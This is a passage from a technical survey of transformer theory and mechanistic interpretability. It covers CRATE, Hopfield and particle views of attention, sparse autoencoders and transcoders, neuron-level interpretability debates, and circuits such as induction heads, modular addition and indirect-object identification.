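| CRATE (60) | Text loss | 3.37 | 3.04 (64) |
| CRATE-α (120) | Text loss | 3.14 | 2.85 (124) |
| Attention only, shared matrices (102) | WikiText loss | 4.65 | 4.13 (124) |
| Attention only, separate matrices (122) | WikiText loss | 4.19 | 4.13 (124) |

The original CRATE scaled badly. Its 78-million-parameter version did no better on ImageNet than an ordinary model with 6 million parameters. On text, halving the size of an ordinary GPT-2 raises the loss by about 0.19, and switching from the smaller GPT-2 to CRATE raises it by another 0.33. Yang, Li and colleagues stopped training the larger text model at 55% of the planned steps, so CRATE-α might have narrowed its gap with more training.

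The last two rows test the requirement that queries, keys and values share one matrix. With a shared matrix, the score between two tokens is the same whichever one supplies the query, and no token with an equally long projection can score higher against a given token than that token scores against itself. Such a head therefore mostly matches similar tokens. Separate matrices helped by more than their extra parameters would explain, since the 122-million-parameter model with separate matrices beat a 182-million-parameter model with shared ones on five of six measurements.

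Wang and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers contribute only marginally. Their text results partly support this, but their shared-matrix image model scored 71.7% against 79.5% for CRATE, which has more parameters. In the newest work, *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) move $R(Z)$ into the training loss and solve for the other two terms with a different optimisation algorithm. The sparsity step is then a ReLU with no weight matrix. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, this network scored 88.88% with 31% fewer parameters than CRATE, which scored 89.18%.

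Although this result is good for the network, it is awkward for the derivation, because the same objective now leads to both a layer with a feed-forward matrix and a layer without one. Bai and colleagues also cite a design called ToST, whose attention mechanism has linear complexity and is derived from a closely related objective.

### How many subspaces?

In this theory, the head count is the number of subspaces and the head width is their dimension, so counting the subspaces in text would predict the number of heads. But Yu, Buchanan and colleagues choose both numbers by hand, and for their text models they copy the shapes of BERT and GPT-2. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that restates the theory, describes the forward pass as optimising the objective for given subspaces and training as learning the subspaces. Neither process determines the number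 of subspaces, since a network built with twelve heads learns twelve.

A theorem by Wang and colleagues comes closer to a constraint. They assume $N$ tokens, each lying in one of $K$ perpendicular subspaces of dimension $p$, plus noise from the others. Each layer then multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by a constant factor greater than 1, provided that $p$ is at least of order $\log N$. Their conditions on the attention weights can hold only if $p > \frac{32}{9}\ln N$, which is about 30 dimensions for 4,096 tokens. And $K$ perpendicular subspaces fit into the stream only if

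$$K \times p \le d .$$

The standard split is the largest case this inequality allows, and this is the closest the theory of heads comes to deriving it. But with 4,096 tokens and $d = 512$, the two conditions allow one head of dimension 512, eight of dimension 64 or seventeen of dimension 30. The theorem shows that these conditions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. Wang and colleagues expect the result to extend to subspaces that aren't perpendicular, which would remove the upper limit. Several Qwen3 models exceed that limit by up to a factor of two and work well.

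Yu, Buchanan and colleagues would probably not count any of this as a refutation. They say they chose the simplest construction at each stage, and that any part can be swapped for another with the same role. They aim for a network whose operations have a known purpose, not the highest score. There is some evidence that this helps, since CRATE's attention, when trained to classify images, outlines objects better than an ordinary model's, though both do poorly (an average precision of 1.0 against 0.4, out of 100, in one segmentation test). Wang and colleagues likewise call their model of tokens idealised and accept that ordinary attention may suit real tokens better. These replies are reasonable, but they are inconsistent with the claim that the principle singles out the transformer.

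### Attention as retrieval from memory

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, stores patterns and completes damaged ones. Its patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are lists of plus and minus ones, and so is its current state $q$. Each update lowers or preserves an energy if the entries change one at a time:

$$E(q) = -\tfrac12 \sum_i (q \cdot x_i)^2, \qquad q \leftarrow \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i (q \cdot x_i)\,x_i\Big).$$

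Such a network reliably stores only about 0.14 random patterns per dimension. Krotov and Hopfield (2016) raised this limit by replacing the square with functions that grow faster. Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the idea to real-valued vectors with the energy

$$E(q) = -\frac1\beta \log \sum_i e^{\beta\, q \cdot x_i} + \tfrac12 \lVert q \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

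Its gradient is $q$ minus a softmax-weighted average of the patterns. A full gradient step therefore replaces $q$ by that average:

$$q \leftarrow \sum_i \text{softmax}_i(\beta\, q \cdot x_i)\, x_i .$$

This is attention, with the query as the state and the keys as the stored patterns. With two patterns, 1 and −1, the update is $q \leftarrow \tanh(\beta q)$. If $\beta = 4$, a state of 0.3 moves to 0.83 and then to 0.997, so the network has recalled the pattern 1. If $\beta = 1$, the state drifts towards 0, the average of the two patterns.

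The softmax follows from the energy, but Ramsauer and colleagues chose an energy whose gradient gives a softmax. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes a wider family, including energies that retrieve a pattern exactly, which a softmax can't do because it gives every pattern a positive weight. According to the same paper, the match with a transformer requires a single head, identity matrices in place of the learned projections, and $\beta$ set to $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. So the scale factor is chosen rather than derived, and the theory doesn't account for multiple heads.

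Learned projections can be added, but in the version in *Attractor Memory for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), each value is a function of its key. A head could then copy only the directions it uses for matching, whereas an ordinary head can find a token by its position and copy its meaning. The update also replaces the old state, so the derivation doesn't produce the residual addition. It doesn't produce the feed-forward layer either, although storing trained vectors instead of tokens would give a similar layer, with a softmax in place of the ReLU.

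Modern Hopfield networks can store a number of patterns exponential in their dimension. The only constraint this places on head width is that it should grow at least with the logarithm of the number of tokens, which several of the capacity bounds also imply. We can't use trained transformers to test whether reading attention as Hopfield retrieval is right, because their attention heads would compute the same update under any other reading.

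### Tokens as particles

The third approach treats depth as time. Each token is a particle on the unit sphere, where normalisation keeps it, and each layer moves it a short distance. In the simplest version, queries, keys and values all equal the tokens, there is no feed-forward layer, and token $t$ moves with velocity

$$\dot{x}_t = \text{the part of } \sum_s \alpha_{ts}\, x_s \text{ perpendicular to } x_t, \qquad \alpha_{ts} \propto e^{\beta\, x_t \cdot x_s}.$$

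Tokens attract one another, and similar tokens attract most strongly. Their motion always increases the total $\sum_{s,t} e^{\beta\, x_s \cdot x_t}$. Without the softmax's division, this motion would be gradient ascent on the total. The division changes only each token's speed.

For two tokens at an angle $\theta$, the angle shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{2\sin\theta}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}} .$$

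If one layer counts as one unit of time, two perpendicular tokens with $\beta = 1$ come within 1° of each other after about five layers. With $\beta = 10$, they move only half a degree closer in 96 layers, while two tokens that start 20° apart come within 1° after about three. Similar tokens therefore merge quickly into groups, and the groups can stay apart for a very long time. Wang and colleagues cite work by Geshkovski and colleagues that characterises such clusters for multi-head attention. They also cite Alcalde and colleagues, who replaced the softmax with a choice of the highest score and showed that the tokens settle into clusters as the number of layers goes to infinity.

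This is an analysis of attention more than a derivation of it. It assumes the softmax and the residual addition, which supply the force and the motion. More heads would add more forces, but the theory doesn't favour any particular number. The embedding dimension only sets the dimension of the sphere. The theory does predict that tokens in a deep attention-only network merge, which is close to rank collapse. But real layers have different weights and feed-forward parts, and tokens in a language model attend only to earlier ones, so the argument about the total no longer applies. Wang and colleagues criticise theoretical work of this kind for lacking tests on real images or text, and there is no competitive trained model to compare.

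### One formula and three explanations

All three theories contain the same step. If a CRATE head covers the whole space, or a Hopfield network stores the tokens themselves, each token moves towards

$$\sum_s \text{softmax}_s(\beta\, x_t \cdot x_s)\, x_s ,$$

as it does in the particle model. Yet in one theory this compresses tokens while keeping them spread out within their subspaces, in another it recalls a stored pattern, and in the third it merges tokens into points. The success of the formula can't decide between them.

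Only CRATE rules out much of what ordinary transformers do. It doesn't allow separate query, key and value matrices, or a wide feed-forward layer with separate input and output weights. Models improved when researchers lifted these restrictions. Even Yu, Buchanan and colleagues replaced the derived output matrix with a freely trained one, because this made training much faster. The Hopfield and particle theories have avoided such failures mainly because they restrict the design less.

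### Why universal approximation doesn't choose a design

Universal approximation theorems seem to offer a more direct justification. They state that some transformer can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, however small the allowed error. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) reports that Yun and colleagues proved this first for functions that treat all positions alike, and then for all continuous functions by adding position encodings. Their proof divides the possible inputs into small cubes, uses attention to give each token a label that depends on its whole context, and uses the feed-forward layers to map each label to the correct output.

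Far smaller designs pass the same test. Abbasi and Hooshmand report that one attention layer with a single head and low-rank weight matrices is enough if a feed-forward network follows it. Two attention layers without a feed-forward network are also enough. These designs can be so small because the theorems allow some other part to grow without limit. If each number can take ten values, a sequence of four tokens with eight numbers each has $10^{32}$ cubes. The theorems also cover only what a design can express, not whether it can be trained to do so.

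Failing the test needn't matter either. Luo and colleagues showed that transformers can't approximate some continuous functions if position enters only through relative distances inside the softmax. If all the tokens are identical, such a model produces the same output at every position. Rotary encodings have the same limitation, yet many of today's language models use them.

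## Neurons, directions and heads as units of explanation

Even a successful derivation of the transformer would not show what a particular trained model has learned. The weights determine that, but GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, has about 1.5 billion of them, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore explain models in terms of larger parts, mainly neurons, learned directions, attention heads and components of the weights. Developers choose the numbers of neurons and heads, so anyone who uses these as units assumes that the developers' divisions match the ones the model learned.

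### Four kinds of part

A neuron is one number in the hidden layer of a feed-forward layer. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in all. Each neuron computes an activation from the stream vector, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the stream. In the gated layers of newer models, the activation is

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i,$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the dot products of the stream vector with two learned vectors. This product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a negative activation adds the output vector in reverse. Researchers often study the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles.

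A feature's direction can be a pattern across thousands of neurons and doesn't have to line up with any one of them. Researchers look for these patterns by training a second network on the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. In this usage, strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept, so a correlation alone isn't enough.

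An attention head is a larger unit, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 of them. A weight component is a piece of a weight matrix, chosen so that all the pieces add up to the original matrix. It can be smaller than a head or extend across several heads.

Neurons have an advantage over arbitrary directions because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the hidden layer would therefore change what the network computes, whereas the residual stream has no special coordinates. This makes a neuron a real part of the computation, though it may have no simple meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) uses learned directions rather than neurons as its units because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things.

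### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers first run the model on a lot of text and save the vectors $x$ from one place, such as the residual stream after the tenth layer. The model's weights stay fixed from then on.

The SAE's encoder turns each saved vector into a list of strengths, one per dictionary entry:

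$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

The list is usually many times longer than $x$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the dictionary's directions $d_j$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j .$$

Training adjusts both halves to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large strengths and pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Every $d_j$ has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

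Suppose a model has stored three features in two dimensions, 120° apart, as some of the toy networks did. If only the first is active, with strength 0.8, an encoder that uses the same three directions gets dot products of 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves the correct strengths. But the penalty then shrinks the first one. If $f$ is the SAE's estimate of that strength, the loss is $(0.8 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 0.8 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the SAE outputs 0.75. A common variant, the TopK SAE, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths.

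The sparsity penalty can also make an SAE learn the wrong features. Suppose a model uses two perpendicular directions for "starts with s" and "snake", and both have strength 1 whenever the word "snake" appears. Representing them separately incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single direction halfway between them needs a strength of only $\sqrt 2$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. The SAE may therefore learn a "snake" feature that includes the initial s, and an "initial s" feature that activates on every s-word except "snake". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) lists this problem, called absorption, among the known faults of learned dictionaries.

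A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2$ replaces the first term of the loss. It substitutes for the layer's computation rather than describing what a vector contains, as an SAE does, and researchers use it to trace how one feature leads to the next.

### SAEs on a network that has learned nothing

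The usual way to check an SAE feature is to have a language model describe it and then test the description. In one common test, a second language model receives the description and passages with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the feature is active on the marked tokens.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to networks with random weights, which have no learned computation to explain. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the trained and random models, with dictionaries 64 times as wide as the stream and 32 active entries per token, and scored 100 features from each SAE. In the larger models, the trained and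 random networks had nearly the same scores, and nearly the same results on several standard measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the vectors.

A random network gives a token the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can find a direction for "snake" and a language model can describe it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector as a control, the scores fell almost to chance.

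Heap and colleagues write that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and that the problem is relying on average scores. In random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features should. The scores did separate random from trained networks in the smallest models, and other researchers found a clear difference in a one-layer language model and in models of chess. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network computes something, if only by preserving the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE might describe that faithfully. Their result undermines a score that many SAE papers relied on, but it doesn't rule out that a good SAE could pass a better test.

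### Which directions come back

A better test is to train the same dictionary twice from different random starting weights. Features that belong to the model should appear both times. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using transcoders for one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run. That was just 5,500 more than in a dictionary of 128,000 features, an eighth of the size.

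The layer has a similar number of neuron poles, 20,480. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions, which partly explains the similarity. These copies made up about half of the features that recurred in the million-entry dictionary and more than three quarters in one with 32,000 entries. In the late layers of the Gemma models, copies of neurons accounted for 58 to 83% of all feature activations.

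They also compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron copies alone scored the same, and the remaining features together scored about 0.05.

The remaining features still have meaning. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most strongly active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Transcoder features also stayed easier to interpret at weak activations, where single neurons respond to several different things. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model really represents the extra concepts. A dictionary trained on text could learn phrases just because they are common, even if the model never uses them as units.

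Even good features can be hard to work with. According to Anthropic, a short transcript can activate thousands to millions of them, many of which concern syntax or the choice of a particular word. Features that look alike may also do different things. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two transcoder features that both respond to the word "green" and favour green-related words, yet affect the model's behaviour differently.

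### Circuits made of neurons

If the stable part of a learned dictionary consists largely of neurons, the dictionary may not be necessary. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement by looking for the fewest internal units that can make Llama 3.1 8B prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activation. The kept units form a circuit, which is faithful if most of the preference remains with only those units intact, and complete if removing them destroys most of it.

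Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they wrongly treated the outputs of the feed-forward layer as neurons. Those outputs form a vector in the residual stream, which has no special coordinates. Using the hidden activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better estimate of each unit's effect, after which about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model itself.

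This is strong evidence about the comparison with SAEs, but the main test used simple sentences built from templates. The method also treats attention weights as constants when it estimates effects, so it can find neurons whose information a head moved but cannot explain why the head attended to the token that information came from.

### From 1.7% to 90%

A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons do make sense. He had earlier helped to make the opposite case. One of the standard examples for that case was a neuron in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. When he looked at it again, he concluded that it detects V-shapes.

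Cammarata attributes most neurons that seem to mix meanings to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself". In image models covering a 300-fold range of sizes, he saw smaller networks learn coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated concepts together.

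The headline numbers look like a huge advance on his earlier project at OpenAI. The GPT-2 XL figures come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% interpreted | about 70% with one main meaning | about 90% with one main job |
| Counted | neurons | neurons | poles |
| Sample | whole model of 307,200 | 500 at random | preliminary audits |

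These percentages measure different things. In 2023, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activation on every token. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a neuron with one clear meaning could score low because the explanation was poor or because the strength of its activation was hard to predict. The newer figures measure whether a neuron has one main meaning, and the tools for finding that meaning are much better.

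The 2023 and Qwen3-32B results also come from different models and count different units. A neuron that responds to sailing at one pole and tax law at the other would be one mixed unit if neurons are counted, but two clean units if poles are counted. Cammarata says that the share also changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing, and that the number is only a rough guide. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since with 500 neurons the margin of error on the 70% is about four points.

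The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, likewise says that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The two GPT-2 XL figures do come from the same network, so they show that much of the earlier failure came from the methods and the standard of success. Someone could measure the improvement properly by writing new explanations for the same neurons and scoring them with the 2023 method.

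A loose enough description can fit almost any set of examples, so how well it predicts a neuron's behaviour is a better test than how plausible it sounds. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata at Goodfire had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using a description, a judge model distinguished text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with simulated ones based on the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

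### What a neuron adds to the stream

All these measures start from the inputs that make a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks instead at what the neuron writes. A neuron adds the same vector every time, with only the sign and strength changing. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper.

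In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to other layers across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the test is whether two concepts appear together in a single contribution. A neuron that helps with unrelated facts on different occasions can pass, as the John neuron does. This may be the right standard for tracing a computation, since later layers receive only the output vector, but it is less useful for predicting when the neuron will fire.

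In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. The neurons they selected usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did.

### A clean neuron is not a complete explanation

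Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he also finds Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic.

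The number of neurons involved makes this objection more serious. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in their model's selected experts (the parts of a feed-forward layer that it uses for a given token), and the loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons needed to keep the loss within the same rise in 23 open models. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 2 to 4% of those were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, about 6,000 to 11,000 neurons per token would be unexplained in the largest model. Even if the meaning of every neuron were known, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, another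 paper from November 2026, examines whether a different set of neurons could have produced the same effect.

Superposition would also remain in the residual stream even if every neuron were easy to interpret. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap. The theory of embedding dimension concerns this overlap, and Cammarata's audits concern the hidden layer. If both are right, a neuron's activation is easy to interpret but the stream it writes to is not, and a learned dictionary may still be useful there.

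### Is a head a natural unit?

The softmax makes each head a distinct unit, much as the ReLU does for each neuron. But a neuron writes along a single direction, while a head of width 64 can write to a 64-dimensional subspace. This subspace has no preferred axes, because rotating the values and reversing the rotation in $W_i^O$ leaves the head's output unchanged. One head can therefore do several unrelated jobs, such as copying names in one context and closing brackets in another.

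Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the SAE features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Some of these roles may have something in common that nobody has noticed yet, as the V-shape neuron's roles did. Models built for a known task give clearer evidence that one head can have several roles, because in some of them a single head handled five possible distances between tokens.

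Computations also spread across heads, as parity did in the small modular-addition model. Heads in the same layer of a language model compare much of the same information.

One result suggests that heads are more than arbitrary slices. When Tokui and colleagues used a quarter as many heads, each four times as wide, the number that retrieved relevant passages stayed at six or seven. If retrieval required a fixed number of dimensions, one or two of the wide heads should have been enough. Retrieval may instead require a certain number of separate attention patterns, although a count from such small models is weak evidence. A head seems to be a natural unit for determining where the model attends, but there is little reason to expect each head to have one function or each function to fill exactly 64 dimensions.

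### Taking attention and weights apart

With newer methods, researchers look for smaller units inside attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained replacement for a whole attention layer, much as a transcoder replaces a feed-forward layer. The replacement has many more heads than the original, but each writes along a single direction and only a few are active for any token. Several known kinds of head appeared in it in a more specialised form. Like a transcoder, though, the replacement is a second model that only approximates the first.

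Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, keep the original heads and break up their scores. If the attending token's vector is a sum of features $f_i d_i$ and the other token's is a sum $g_j d_j$, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}(t,s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j \left(d_i\, W^{QK} d_j^\top\right).$$

One pair of features might be "needs a noun" at the attending token and "is a noun" at the other. Such pairs explain the part that Arora and colleagues hold constant, but 50 active features at each token give 2,500 pairs for one score. The explanation also depends on having the right features, and the softmax still normalizes each score against those of all the other tokens.

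Weight decomposition avoids choosing neurons, heads or activation directions in advance. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components of rank 1:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

A small network estimates how much each component matters for the current input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. If $g_c = 0$, scaling the component by any amount from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output, so the model isn't using it on that input. Another term in the loss keeps the $g_c$ values small, so that as few components as possible count as necessary.

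The components must add up to the real weights, so successful training leaves no residual error, unlike with an SAE. A component can also span several heads, because a component of the joint query matrix may use columns from all of them. If components regularly stayed within single heads anyway, that would be good evidence that the division into heads follows the model's own structure. The 2025 experiments couldn't settle this for language models because they used toy networks whose correct decomposition was known in advance.

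## Mechanisms found inside language models

A mechanistic explanation of a model's behaviour needs an algorithm for that behaviour, a list of the parts of the model that carry out each step, and experiments in which changing those parts changes the behaviour as the algorithm predicts. The experiments are needed because several different algorithms can fit the same activations. Knowing what each neuron or head responds to isn't enough, because it doesn't explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer.

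Ablation removes a component from a trained model by setting its output to zero or to its average, then measures what the model can no longer do. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If some activation represents Texas, replacing it with the matching activation from a prompt about Oakland should change the answer to "Sacramento". Ablation shows whether the model depends on a component, and patching can also show what information the component carries. Both methods can mislead, because an ablated component looks useless if another takes over its role, and a patched activation can put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use.

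### Induction in trained models

Trained models perform induction, the lookup that is provably much harder with one layer than with two, using a pair of heads in different layers. Take the tokens "Mrs Dursley met Mrs". The first head attends from each token to the one before it and writes down what it finds:

| Position | Token | What the first head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | nothing useful |
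| 2 | Dursley | "preceded by Mrs" |
| 3 | met | "preceded by Dursley" |
| 4 | Mrs | "preceded by met" |

At position 4, the second head's query represents "Mrs". It matches the key at position 2, which contains "preceded by Mrs", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then copies the token at that position, which makes "Dursley" more likely to come next.

The match depends on both heads' weights. If $e$ is the embedding of "Mrs", the first head has added $e\,W_1^{OV}$ to the stream at position 2, and the second head's score for that position therefore includes

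$$e\,W_2^{QK}\,(W_1^{OV})^\top e^\top .$$

The circuit works if this number is large when the two tokens are the same and small when they differ. The same matrices apply to every token, so the pair can continue sequences that never appeared in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this to identify induction heads. They showed models a repeated sequence of random tokens, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token and made that token more likely to be predicted next.

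They then followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in predictions as a model reads more of a text, as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. This difference stayed below 0.15 nats until models had seen about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, then barely changed. A gain of 0.4 nats gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed during the same period as the rise, and one-layer models showed neither.

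The timing alone could be a coincidence, especially since nearly all the models were trained on the same text in the same order. But when Olsson and colleagues ablated the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They also changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which makes the first head of the pair unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Induction heads should also cause errors when a repeated word is followed by something new. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Potter" appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once induction heads had formed.

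In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that passed the random-token test also did more abstract work. One attended from a word in one language to the word that should come next in a translation. Another matched lines of text by category, pairing "January bird" with "April fish", and put about 65% of its attention on correct positions. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, so they had only correlational evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning there. The mechanism could also have changed later without altering the constant 0.4 nats.

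### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers trained on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. With 113 as that number, 100 + 50 gives 37. The model treats each number as an angle on a circle. For a frequency $\omega = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, its embedding represents $a$ by $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two inputs through the identity

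$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

and a similar one for the sine. The output matrix then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$. This is largest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

One frequency gives the right answer only a small lead. With $k = 1$, the wrong answers 36 and 38 both score 0.998. If the model averages the scores for $k = 1$ and $k = 15$, no wrong answer scores above 0.92. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the original models used between three and eight frequencies.

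Nanda and colleagues found the waves in the weights and activations, then checked the algorithm with ablations in Fourier space, which remove chosen frequencies instead of chosen heads or neurons. The algorithm also helped explain grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues tracked the parts of the algorithm through training and saw them strengthen gradually before the sudden improvement on new examples. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), that improvement comes when training removes the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general algorithm.

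This is among the most complete explanations of any trained transformer, but finding it depended on choosing the right coordinates. Models trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they too use only a few frequencies when each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm. When the modulus is a prime such as 7, every nonzero number is a power of one base, here 3, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which leaves a remainder of 1. The model multiplies numbers by adding these exponents on a circle.

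### Which name comes next?

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the first large circuit found in a real language model, GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. It consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

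| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token heads | mark the token after the first "John" as preceded by "John" |
| Induction heads | use that mark to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | bring this information to the final "to" and turn attention there away from "John" |
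| Name movers | attend from "to" to "Mary" and copy the name |
| Negative name movers | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | copy "Mary" when the ordinary name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to contribute to its performance. With the other 118 heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's average preference for the right name. This figure depends partly on what replaces the outputs of the ablated heads, and because it is an average, it can hide large errors in both directions on individual prompts. They took the results as support for their explanation, but also as a sign that it had gaps.

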